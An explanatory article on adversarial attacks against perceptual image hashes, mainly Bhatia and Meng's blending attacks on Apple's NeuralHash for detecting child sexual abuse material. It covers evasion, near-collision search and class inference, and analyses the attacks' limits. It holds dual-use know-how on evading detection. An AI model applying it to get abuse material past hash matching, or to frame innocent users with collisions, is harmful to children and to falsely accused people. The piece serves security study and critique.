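# Evading image classifiers and image hashes by blending images, and what a network's near-linearity means for its security

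## What are decision boundaries, image hashes and black-box attacks?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "church" or "French horn". An image hash is a program that turns a picture into a short code, which a service can compare with a list of codes to recognise pictures already on file. Both have far fewer possible outputs than there are possible pictures, so for some pictures a very slight change is enough to change the output. Finding such changes on purpose is a branch of computer security. One method is to mix a second picture faintly into the first and watch the output. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) tried this on a hash that Apple had designed to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They found that the hash's output changed almost in proportion to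 how much of the second picture they mixed in.

### Pictures as points

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. This list can be treated as a vector, the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Distance and direction work in this space much as they do on paper. Altering a picture slightly moves its point a short distance. Blending two pictures $x$ and $x_0$ into $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)x_0$ gives a point on the straight line between them, with $\alpha$ running from 0 at $x_0$ to 1 at $x$.

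A classifier computes a score for each class at every point and returns the class with the highest score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write this as $C(x) = \arg\max_c F_c(x)$, where $F_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$. What matters to an attacker is a gap between scores. If the original picture has the label $c^*$, the gap at an altered picture $x'$ is

$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(x') - F_{c^*}(x'),$$

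the best rival's score minus the score of the original label. It is negative wherever the original label still wins and positive wherever some other label has overtaken it. The points where $S = 0$ form the decision boundary. The margin of a picture is the winner's lead over the runner-up, so at the original picture it equals $-S$.

The gradient of $S$ is the list of rates at which the gap changes as each pixel value changes. It points in the direction in which $S$ rises fastest. At a point on the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the normal vector there.

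A camera with two pixels shows how the margin, the gradient and the distance to the boundary are related. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, the labels are "night" and "day", and the day score minus the night score is $S = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. The picture (0.4, 0.2) gives $S = -3$, so its label is "night" with a margin of 3. The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5, and the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by that length, 3/5 = 0.6. A step of 0.6 along the normal vector reaches the boundary at (0.76, 0.68). Brightening only the second pixel takes a step of 0.75. Brightening only the first can't reach the boundary, because its brightness would have to be 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1.

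Knowing the normal vector helps little here, but it helps a lot in 150,528 dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given normal vector. If the boundary is flat, crossing it in a typical random direction takes a step about 388 times longer (the square root of 150,528) than crossing it along the normal vector, and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. A real classifier's boundary bends, so the normal vector at one point may be a poor guide to crossing it at another.

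### How large is a change?

Attackers want alterations that a person would overlook, so researchers need a way to measure how large an alteration is. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any single value. The two can differ widely. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.9 and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.01, while shifting one value by 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

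Neither takes any account of what the picture shows. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to, by comparing average brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{C_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the mean of a picture's pixel values, $\sigma^2$ for their variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two pictures, and the constants keep the fractions stable when the other terms are tiny. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1. Identical pictures score 1, while a picture and its photographic negative score below zero because their covariance is negative. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly gives the range as 0 to 1. Struppek and colleagues print constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009, which are the squares of the 0.01 and 0.03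 that Bhatia and Meng print. Larger constants pull the result towards 1, so SSIM figures from the two papers are only loosely comparable if both used the constants they printed. SSIM also drops sharply when a picture is shifted sideways or rotated, even if a viewer would hardly care. Bhatia and Meng point out that this does no harm in their case, because blending leaves every pixel where it was.

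### Two kinds of hash

In computer science, "hash" usually means something quite unlike an image hash. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, turns any file into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file flips about half of the bits in the hash, in no discernible pattern. Cryptographers want this avalanche effect because it lets anyone check that a file has arrived intact. It also makes SHA-256 useless for recognising a photograph that somebody has resized or saved again at lower quality.

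A perceptual hash, by contrast, aims to give equal or close codes to pictures that look alike. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls the two approaches hard and soft hashing. Each bit of a perceptual hash is in effect a yes-or-no classifier with its own decision boundary, so a 96-bit hash has 96 boundaries. This is why attacks on classifiers often also work on hashes.

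The usual measure of closeness between codes is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. Hamming similarity is the share of bits on which they agree. Two random 96-bit codes agree on 48 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so their similarity averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 30,000 photographs without people and 30,000 of celebrities' faces. For the photographs without people, every bit was 1 in between 35% and 65% of the codes. For the faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, so two unrelated faces will agree on somewhat more than half their bits on average.

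Bhatia and Meng describe an ideal hash as a standard for real ones. It returns the same code for any two pictures that look alike, and a new, random-looking code for any other picture. As a picture gradually changed from the original, its ideal code would stay the same, then change to an unrelated one. No hash can give the same code to every pair of pictures that look alike, because a long enough series of tiny alterations can turn any picture into any other, and the code has to change somewhere along the way. A practical hash can at best keep its boundaries far from the pictures that matter.

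How a service compares hash codes matters as much as the codes themselves. Under exact matching, one differing bit is enough for a picture to escape. Threshold matching tolerates a set number of differing bits, which makes escape harder but lets each code on the list match many more codes. With a tolerance of three bits, a 96-bit code matches 147,537 possible codes. Apple aimed for exact matches. Its *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the main purpose of NeuralHash as producing the same hash for identical and visually similar images, such as a colour photograph and its black-and-white version. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses conventional image processing instead of a neural network, produces 1,152 bits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect codes of that length to be equal only for identical images, so PhotoDNA depends on a distance threshold.

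Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that hundreds of technology companies and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) use PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, to detect CSAM, and that other perceptual hashes are used to find copyright violations and terrorist content. Young and colleagues add that perceptual hashes are used to track altered or unauthorised copies of media, and recommend that a person review possible matches.

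### NeuralHash step by step

NeuralHash first resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and scales its values to lie between −1 and 1, which gives 388,800 numbers. It feeds these into a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights are set by training. Struppek and colleagues identify the network as a modified MobileNetV3, a compact design, with 1.8 million parameters. The network outputs a feature vector $z$ of 128 numbers.

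Apple trained the network with contrastive learning. Each training image was paired with one that looked the same, such as a cropped or rescaled copy, and with another that looked different. Training moved the feature vectors of the matching pair closer together and those of the mismatched pair further apart. Closeness in this kind of training is usually measured by the angle between the vectors. Apple has not published the training data or the exact objective.

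A fixed matrix $B$ of random numbers, with 128 rows and 96 columns, turns the 128 features $z$ into 96 sums, $y = B^{\top}z$. Each sum becomes a 1 if it is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative, and the resulting 96 bits are the hash. Each column of $B$ defines a flat surface through the origin of the feature space, and the corresponding bit records which side of it $z$ lies on. In two dimensions, the surfaces would be lines that cut the plane into wedges, and all feature vectors in a wedge would have the same hash. Computer scientists call this locality-sensitive hashing, because vectors that point in nearly the same direction fall on the same side of most of the surfaces. The hash doesn't record the size of each sum, so it doesn't show how close a picture is to flipping a bit.

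### What an attacker can see, and wants

Attacks differ in what the attacker must know. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute gradients, which give the steepest direction towards a boundary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box setting in its classification of attacks on machine learning. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can make small test changes to see which pixels raise the rival class's score, and estimate the gradient from enough of these changes. If the output is only the final label, most test changes reveal nothing, because the label stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary. Chen and colleagues call label-only access the most practical threat model. Its main drawback is the number of queries needed.

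A hash doesn't quite fit this scheme. Someone who can read the full hash that NeuralHash produces gets 96 yes-or-no answers from each query, but no scores. That is far more information than just "match" or "no match", and Bhatia and Meng assumed this access.

Attackers may also have different goals. Evasion means altering a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it or a matcher fails to recognize it as one on its list. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A collision is a pair of pictures that look different but have the same code. An attacker could use one to make an innocent picture trigger a match, either to incriminate its owner or to swamp the people who review matches. Near-collisions, in which unrelated pictures have unusually similar codes, can also trigger a match if the matcher's threshold is loose enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel distinguish manufactured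 collisions from natural ones, which occur between unmodified photographs.

Under exact matching, evasion needs any one of 96 bits to flip, whereas a collision needs all 96 to come out right. The difference in difficulty is plain in the results of Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*. They had full access to the parameters and altered 10,000 photographs, on the scale from −1 to 1:

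| Goal | Succeeded | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, whole picture altered | 100% | 0.72 | 0.004 | 0.9999 |
| Evasion, few pixels altered | 98.2% | 2.91 | 0.83 | 0.9989 |
| Collision with a listed picture | 90.8% | 20.81 | 0.31 | 0.9647 |

The evasion runs stopped once at least one bit of the hash had flipped, so they demonstrate evasion of exact matching, not of a matcher that tolerates a few differences. The middle row also shows that measures of visibility can disagree. Its alterations changed about 21 of 129,600 pixels on average, at least one of them drastically, so they are very small by SSIM but the largest in the table by $\ell_\infty$.

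### What Apple proposed

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs for known CSAM as users uploaded them to iCloud Photos. Child-safety organisations such as NCMEC would supply hashes of known material. Apple would keep only hashes that at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted, and would ship them encrypted inside the operating system. Each device would compute the NeuralHash of a photograph before upload and compare it with these hashes.

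The comparison used private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) defines a match as a photograph's hash being in the server's set. This definition doesn't involve any distance between hashes, so exact matching is the better description, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as counting near-collisions too. The security blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that rounding errors in a network of more than 200 layers can make the same picture's hash differ by a few bits from one device to another, so Apple would have had to remove those differences or list every variant.

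The device would wrap the encrypted result of each comparison in a "safety voucher" and send it with the photograph. The device could not determine whether a photograph had matched, or how many had. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that this was kept secret because a user who could see the number of matches could learn about the list by adding test pictures and watching whether the count rose. Apple could open the vouchers of matching photographs only once an account had passed a certain number of matches. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching photographs. This threshold was separate from the number of bits by which two codes might differ. Dummy vouchers generated by the device would stop Apple from counting the real matches in an account below the threshold. Once an account passed it, an employee would look at low-resolution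 versions of the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone.

Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. To choose the threshold, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. These figures cover only accidental matches, not deliberate attacks. Hiding the match result protected the list, but the hash function had to run on the user's device. Anyone able to run it could check whether altering a picture changed its code, and under exact matching any change in the code is enough to evade detection.

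A developer rebuilt NeuralHash from code in an earlier version of iOS within weeks of Apple's announcement, and another user produced a collision. Apple replied that this was not the version meant for CSAM detection, according to the title of MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Published measurements therefore describe the versions found on devices, and we don't know how much the final version would have differed.

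Apple never put the plan into operation. It postponed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism and told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, Apple (2023) explained that it had concluded that scanning would endanger users' security and privacy, and that a tool built to look for one kind of content would invite demands to look for others. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that a new version seems to have reached Mac computers in early 2024.

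## What happens to NeuralHash when one image is blended into another?

Bhatia and Meng mixed a photograph of a French horn with one of a church in varying proportions, from all church at $\alpha = 0$ to all horn at $\alpha = 1$. They computed the NeuralHash code of each blend and measured its Hamming similarity to the codes of the two originals.

Most blends of a horn and a church look like neither photograph, so the ideal hash described earlier would give them codes unrelated to both. As the share of the horn rose, similarity to the horn would stay near 0.5, then jump to 1 close to the end, when the church became too faint to notice. Similarity to the church would start at 1, drop to 0.5 almost at once and stay there. Bhatia and Meng also compared each blend with the next one in the series. An ideal hash would give these neighbours either the same code, with a similarity of 1, or unrelated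 codes, with a similarity of about 0.5, so their similarity would jump back and forth between the two values.

### A nearly straight line

With NeuralHash, similarity to the horn rose almost in a straight line as the horn's share grew, and similarity to the church fell the same way, which matched none of these expectations. Bhatia and Meng call the pattern approximately piecewise linear, meaning that the curve is close to a chain of straight segments.

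Some arithmetic shows how far this is from the ideal. Suppose that the codes of the two photographs differ in 48 of their 96 bits, as two random codes do on average, and that the line is perfectly straight. Every two percentage points of blending then flip about one bit:

| Share of the original, α | Similarity to the original, ideal hash | Similarity, straight line | Bits changed, straight line |
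|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1, if the blend still looks the same | 0.975 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | about 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 |
| 0 | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 48 |

An even blend agrees with each of its sources on 72 bits, although it looks like neither. This near-linear change in similarity, whatever its cause, gives an attacker two advantages. An attacker who knows the codes of two pictures can predict roughly how close the code of any mixture will be to each of them. And because similarity changes gradually, an attacker looking for a particular code can tell whether a new mixture is closer to it than the last one.

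Bhatia and Meng repeated the measurement on many random pairs from ImageNette, a small collection of photographs in ten classes, and averaged the curves. The average had the same shape, with narrow 99% confidence intervals. The average is therefore well determined, but each pair's curve need not be straight. If every pair's similarity fell from 1 to 0.5 in a single jump, and the jumps were spread evenly over the range of blending, the average would also be a straight line. The curve for the horn and the church rules this out for that pair. The evasion test below makes it implausible for the others, because a small amount of blending was usually enough to change the code.

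Bhatia and Meng say they compute the Hamming similarity of two codes, but their formula, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, gives the cosine of the angle between them. The codes 1100 and 1000 agree on three bits of four, so their Hamming similarity is 0.75, while their cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. The cosine counts only positions where both codes have a 1, whereas Hamming similarity also counts positions where both have a 0. The two measures are equal when both codes have exactly 48 ones. Both also give about 0.5 for random codes and 1 for equal ones, so the mistake hardly affects the curves. It would matter more if the numbers of ones and zeros were less balanced. Two otherwise random codes with 60 ones each have an expected cosine of about 0.63 and an expected Hamming similarity of about 0.53.

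Lopsided codes do occur, and they may make the ImageNette curves a poor guide to portraits. Bhatia and Meng reason that any set of photographs will do for their experiments, because NeuralHash is meant to work on pictures in general. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give some reason to doubt this. They measured how often each pair of the 96 bits matched across 30,000 codes. For photographs without people, 99.8% of pairs matched between 40% and 60% of the time, as independent bits would. For faces, 14% of pairs fell outside that range. The uneven bits described earlier also leave fewer bits to flip when one face is blended into another.

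### Evasion with a faint second picture

In their first attack, Bhatia and Meng start with a picture $x$ whose code they want to change and an unrelated picture $x_0$. They look for the blend that contains as much of $x$ as possible and still has a different code. With $\mathcal{N}$ standing for NeuralHash, the share of the original in this blend is

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \mid \mathcal{N}(x) \neq \mathcal{N}(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)x_0)\}.$$

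They tried this on 10,000 random image pairs from ImageNette and report success for every pair, with a mean SSIM of 0.981 between the original and the blend. In their example, a picture of a gas pump has a different code once the blend contains 5% of a picture of a cassette player ($\alpha^* = 0.95$), and the blend is hard to tell from the original. The two codes differ in several bits, whereas two or three would differ if the number of changed bits grew in exact proportion to the second picture's share of the blend.

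The 100% success rate is less informative than it looks. At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the second picture, so some blend must have a different code from the original unless the two pictures have the same code. Bhatia and Meng also require a successful blend to show the same thing as the original, which they judge by SSIM, but they give no minimum score. A few blends with a poorly chosen second picture scored below 0.7, so the success rate seems to count every change of code, even when the blend looks visibly different from the original.

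The SSIM is the main result because it measures how faint the second picture can be. Its mean is 0.981, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.0005, which for 10,000 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.026. A score of 0.7 is therefore about eleven standard deviations below the mean. The typical blend is very close to its original, but a small number are much worse than one would expect from the average. An attacker who got one of these poor blends could try a different second picture.

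Bhatia and Meng argue that blending is less visible than rotating, cropping or brightening a picture, and takes less guesswork. It also requires no knowledge of the network, but an attacker with access to the parameters can make a much less visible change. When Hintersdorf and colleagues used gradients to evade exact matching, their altered photographs had a mean SSIM of 0.9999. Blending scores lower, and the large constants that Bhatia and Meng print for SSIM are unlikely to explain the gap, because they push scores upwards.

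### How much does one bit matter?

Success in this test meant changing at least one of the code's 96 bits, which ordinary handling of a photograph often does too. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared the NeuralHash codes of 250,000 Flickr photographs with those of altered copies. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 30%, only 49% of the copies kept exactly the same code, and the median change was a single bit. Enlarging the photographs by half left 74% of the codes unchanged. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in a collection of celebrity portraits that should have shared a code with their counterparts. About 65% of them did not, even though nobody had tried to evade the hash.

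Accidental changes like these make exact matching unreliable. Blending lets an attacker cause such a change on purpose, for practically any picture, and check the result before using it. If the matcher tolerates a few differing bits, Bhatia and Meng's test doesn't show whether the attack works.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, make this complaint about most earlier research on the subject. They cite the blending attack among other work, and argue that studies of perceptual hashes have neglected how far the code must move. They counted an attack as a success only if at least 30% of the bits changed while the picture stayed within a set limit of distortion. They did not test blending. Their own black-box attacks used up to 5,000 queries per picture on 100 photographs and a more recent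 version of NeuralHash. The results depend heavily on the criterion:

| Share of bits that had to change | Success of the three attacks on NeuralHash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88%, 99% and 94% |
| 20% | 23%, 77% and 42% |
| 30% | 14%, 28% and 2% |
| 40% | 0% for all three |

The straight line gives a rough estimate of how blending would perform by the same standard. Changing 10% of the bits would take a blend with a 20% share of the second picture, and changing 30% would take a 60% share, at which point no viewer would mistake the blend for the original. Blending a single random picture into another is therefore mainly an attack on exact or nearly exact matching.

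However, the 30% criterion is too strict a test of whether a real matcher would fail. Madden and colleagues chose it because most pairs of distinct pictures differ by more than that, but a service with a long list would still get many false matches at that threshold. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs and found that their NeuralHash codes differed in 49.7% of bits on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a nearly normal distribution. A difference of 30% is about 3.3 standard deviations below that average, so roughly one unrelated pair in 2,000 would be at least that close. With a list of 100,000 codes, an innocent photograph would match about 50 of them on average. Avoiding these false matches would require a much tighter threshold, and the attacks of Madden and colleagues succeeded far more often when fewer bits had to change.

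### The search for near-collisions

The second attack of Bhatia and Meng runs in the opposite direction. It starts with a target code, and the aim is to make a picture whose own code is as close to the target as possible. Searching all possible pictures would be hopeless, so they searched only mixtures of 250 photographs, 25 from each ImageNette class. A mixture has the form

$$I_p = \sum_{i=1}^{250} p_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{250} |p_i| = 1,$$

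where $x_i$ is one of the photographs and $p_i$ its weight. Weights can be negative, which means subtracting a photograph from the mixture.

They searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, makes new ones from them and favours those whose codes are most similar to the target code. It makes new candidates in two ways, and near-linearity helps with both. The first is to blend two existing mixtures. The result's similarity to the target usually falls between those of its parents, but it can be higher than either. The blend mostly keeps the bits on which the parents agree, and the other bits can fall either way, so it can end up with correct bits from both parents. The second is to alter one weight slightly. This tends to change only a few bits, so a good candidate stays similar to the target. On an ideal hash, either step would produce an unrelated code, and the search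 would be no better than guessing.

Bhatia and Meng ran the search on the codes of 150 other photographs from the same ten classes and found no exact collision. The best mixtures' similarity to their targets averaged about six standard deviations above 0.5. Bhatia and Meng take the standard deviation to be about 0.05, the figure for 96 independent fair bits, so the average similarity was about 0.8, or about 77 of the 96 bits matching.

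Six standard deviations overstates how unusual the result is, because it is measured from 0.5, the expected similarity of a single random code, while the search keeps the best of many. The search starts with 100 mixtures and creates 20 more in each of 50 rounds, for a total of about 1,100. The best of 1,100 random 96-bit codes would have an expected similarity of about 0.67. For real photographs, McKeown and Buchanan measured a standard deviation of 0.060 rather than the assumed 0.05, which corresponds to about 69 independent bits instead of 96. With that spread, the best of 1,100 unrelated photographs would reach about 0.70.

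| What is compared with the target | Expected or average similarity | Matching bits |
|---|---|---|
| One random code | 0.50 | 48 |
| Best of 1,100 random codes | 0.67 | 64 |
| Best of 1,100 unrelated photographs | 0.70 | 67 |
| Best mixture in the search of Bhatia and Meng | about 0.80 | 77 |

The search still beats the most demanding comparison by about ten bits. If the normal curve holds that far out, only about one unrelated photograph in three million would be as close to a given target as the search's average result. Finding one by chance would take about three million evaluations, against 1,100 for the search. The paper's formal security goal makes the right comparison, which is whether an attacker can do better than the best match among equally many random pictures, but the reported "six standard deviations" leaves it out.

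As a control, Bhatia and Meng repeated the search after passing every code through SHA-256, which makes similar codes unrelated and which they later propose as a remedy. The average similarity fell sharply but stayed above 0.5, which they rightly attribute to picking the best of many candidates. If they compared all 256 bits of the SHA-256 output, this baseline is somewhat too low, because similarity varies less between random codes that are longer than NeuralHash's. The best of 1,100 random 256-bit codes would reach only about 0.60.

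These near-collisions would not trigger an exact match, because a mixture that matches 77 bits is wrong on the other 19. A matcher that tolerated 19 wrong bits would wrongly match about one unrelated pair in three million, which would be unworkable with a list of millions of codes. Hintersdorf and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to gradients can produce exact collisions. Bhatia and Meng add that their mixtures often resemble the photograph behind the target code in colour and shape, even though the algorithm had only the code to work from. Some of the closeness is therefore legitimate, because a perceptual hash is supposed to give similar codes to pictures that look somewhat alike.

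### What a code reveals about its picture

An ideal hash code would reveal nothing about what its image shows. In their third attack, Bhatia and Meng tried to guess a photograph's class from its code alone. They used the codes of 500 labelled photographs, 50 from each of the ten ImageNette classes, and tested the method on the codes of 1,000 others, 100 from each class. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

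The method is based on a consequence of near-linearity. If mixing pictures roughly mixes their codes, then a mixture of known codes that adds up to the unknown code $h^*$ points to pictures that resemble the unknown one. Bhatia and Meng therefore looked for weights $p_i$ that make the following quantity small:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i - h^*\Big)^2 - \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The first term measures how far the mixture of known codes $h_i$ is from the target. The second is an entropy, which is small when a few photographs have most of the weight. As printed, the entropy makes sense only for positive weights, although the paper allows negative ones. The attack then adds up the sizes of the weights in each class and predicts the class with the largest total. It needs no access to the hash function after the 500 known codes are computed, so it would work for someone who had only a list of codes.

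The codes revealed a significant amount about an image's class. Accuracy varied widely between classes and tended to be higher for those whose photographs have a clear subject and little clutter. When Bhatia and Meng passed the codes through SHA-256 first, overall accuracy fell to about 10%, as it should if the method was picking up real similarities between codes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite earlier classification attacks on NeuralHash with accuracy of up to 52% in some categories.

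The test doesn't show how much of this leak is due to near-linearity. Any hash that gives close codes to similar pictures will reveal something about their class, because photographs of churches tend to look more like one another than like photographs of French horns. An attacker could skip the mixing and simply guess the class of the known code closest to the target's. Bhatia and Meng don't report how well that would have worked. The task was also easy in some respects. The attacker knew that the picture belonged to one of ten quite different classes and had labelled examples of each from the same collection. Telling ten equally likely classes apart takes only 3.3 bits of information, and the code has 96 bits.

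Recovering the picture itself is far harder. Madden and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct pictures from their codes. Reconstructions from NeuralHash codes had a mean SSIM of 0.29 for celebrity faces and 0.14 for a more varied set of photographs. None of the reconstructed faces could be matched to the person in the original.

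## Why does the hash change gradually, and what does that show?

Every image hash must change somewhere between two pictures with different codes, but its design determines whether it changes gradually or all at once. NeuralHash's last step cuts the feature space with 96 random surfaces, which largely explains the nearly straight line. This step also explains why a faint second picture usually changed the code.

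### Similar pictures cannot always share a code

If a hash gave equal codes to any two pictures closer together than some small distance ε, it would give every picture the same code. The blend between any two pictures can be divided into steps shorter than ε, so each mixture would have the same code as the next, and the two originals would have the same code too. A hash that gives two pictures different codes must therefore have a boundary somewhere on the blend between them, and pictures just either side of it have different codes however alike they look. Stored pictures have whole-number pixel values, so the steps can't be arbitrarily short, but the argument needs only steps of one brightness level in one pixel, which nobody would notice.

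This means that the ideal hash against which Bhatia and Meng judge NeuralHash cannot exist. It would have to give similar pictures the same code and dissimilar pictures different codes, but a hash that gives any two similar pictures the same code must give every picture the same code.

They model the ideal as an imaginary oracle that returns a random code for each new picture, unless the picture is similar to an earlier one, when it repeats the earlier code. Its answers depend on the order of the queries. If someone submits a blend between two pictures in small steps, from one end to the other, every step gets the same code. If they submit the two ends first, they get two unrelated codes, and as they fill in the middle they eventually reach a picture that is similar to two earlier ones with different codes. The definition doesn't specify which code to repeat. A real hash is a fixed function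 with no memory of earlier queries, so falling short of this oracle is not a flaw specific to NeuralHash. Hashes differ in how near the first boundary lies to a given picture.

The chain argument also no longer works if the matcher tolerates a few differing bits, because equality carries over from one link of a chain to the next but "differs in at most ten bits" does not. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, uses the same fact about equality to prove that differences between codes obey the triangle inequality. So the bits that change at each step of a blend must add up to at least the number by which the two ends differ. If the ends differ in 48 bits and the blend has 20 steps, a gradual hash can change two or three bits at a time. A hash that stays constant and then jumps changes all 48 in one step, and the two nearly identical pictures on either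 side of the jump would fail to match under any sensible tolerance. The flat curve with a sudden jump that Bhatia and Meng expected from an ideal hash therefore suits exact matching, while threshold matching works better with gradual change.

### Random cuts and the angle between features

Charikar's paper also describes the kind of random cut that NeuralHash uses. A random vector $r$, whose coordinates come from a normal distribution, sets the direction of each cut. For two feature vectors at an angle θ, in radians,

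$$\Pr[\text{the two bits differ}] = \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Charikar credits the method to Goemans and Williamson, who used it to find approximate solutions to a problem about splitting networks in two. The formula can be derived in two dimensions, because only the part of $r$ that lies in the plane of the two vectors affects either bit. That part is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, and the cut is the line through the origin at right angles to it. The bits differ when this line passes between the two vectors, which happens with probability θ/π. Vectors at right angles therefore differ in half their bits on average, and vectors 18° apart differ in a tenth.

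This links features to codes, but the link from pictures to features depends on the network. A toy model fills the gap with two assumptions. One is that features blend as pictures do, so that a mixture with share α of the first picture has the feature vector $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)z_0$. The other is that $z_1$ and $z_0$ have equal length and are at right angles. The mixture's features then make an angle with $z_1$ of

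$$\theta = \arctan\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

and the expected similarity to the first picture is $1 - \theta/\pi$. That gives 1, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.5 at α = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. A straight line would give 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5. The two curves are never more than 0.023 apart, or about two bits in 96. The model's curve is a shallow S, twice as steep in the middle as at the ends, and "approximately piecewise linear", as Bhatia and Meng describe their curves, would fit it well.

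The right angle is a realistic assumption for ordinary photographs. McKeown and Buchanan measured an average difference of 49.7% between unrelated photographs, which corresponds to an angle of 89.5°. The spread of their measurements also fits. Angles between random directions in 128 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 5°. Combined with the chance variation of 96 random cuts, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.058 in the share of differing bits, close to the 0.060 they measured. Faces probably have smaller angles between them because their codes are less varied, but this makes little difference for faint blends. At 80° instead of 90°, a 5% share of the second picture still flips 1.6 bits on average.

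The assumption that the two feature vectors have equal length is more doubtful. If one were twice as long as the other, blends would be more similar to it, and the two similarity curves would cross where its picture made up only a third of the blend. The assumption fails for blank pictures. Darkening a photograph by scaling down its pixel values is the same as blending it with black, and lowering contrast usually means blending it with plain grey. Under the toy model, an even blend of this kind should flip a quarter of the bits, but Struppek and colleagues found that reducing brightness or contrast had almost no effect on the hash. Perhaps blank pictures have very short feature vectors, or training made the network insensitive to such changes. Struppek and colleagues suspect that Apple's training relied mainly on changes of colour. Either way, the model can only describe blends of two pictures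 that both have some content.

### Ninety-six chances to fail

The toy model also gives the odds that a blend changes the code. If each of $n$ bits flips independently with probability θ/π, the chance that at least one flips is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^n.$$

| Share of the original, α | Average bits flipped, of 96 | Chance of at least 1 flip | Chance of at least 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
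| 0.98 | 0.6 | 47% | practically none |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 80% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 99.96% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 9.8 | over 99.99% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 24 | practically certain | over 99.9% |

At α = 0.95, the share in Bhatia and Meng's gas-pump example, each bit has a 1.7% chance of flipping. The chance of a changed code is 80% because the code has 96 bits and a flip in any of them changes it. With the same blend, a 32-bit code would change 42% of the time and a 256-bit code 99% of the time. Designers want long codes because they can distinguish more pictures, but under exact matching each extra bit makes a genuine match more likely to fail. A matcher that tolerates a fixed percentage of differing bits avoids this problem, because the expected percentage stays at 1.7% whatever the code's length, and the actual percentage varies less around it in longer codes.

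The model also accounts for the few poor results among Bhatia and Meng's 10,000 pairs. Half of all pairs should have a changed code by the time the second picture's share reaches about 2%, but the worst pair in 10,000 would need about 23%, enough to be plainly visible. Such a long tail is expected because success depends on where the first of 96 randomly placed boundaries falls, so the poor results need not mean those pictures are unusual.

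We can test the assumption that bits flip independently against McKeown and Buchanan's measurements of altered photographs. The last column below gives the formula's result for the average number of changed bits.

| Alteration | Average bits changed | Codes unchanged, measured | Codes unchanged, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
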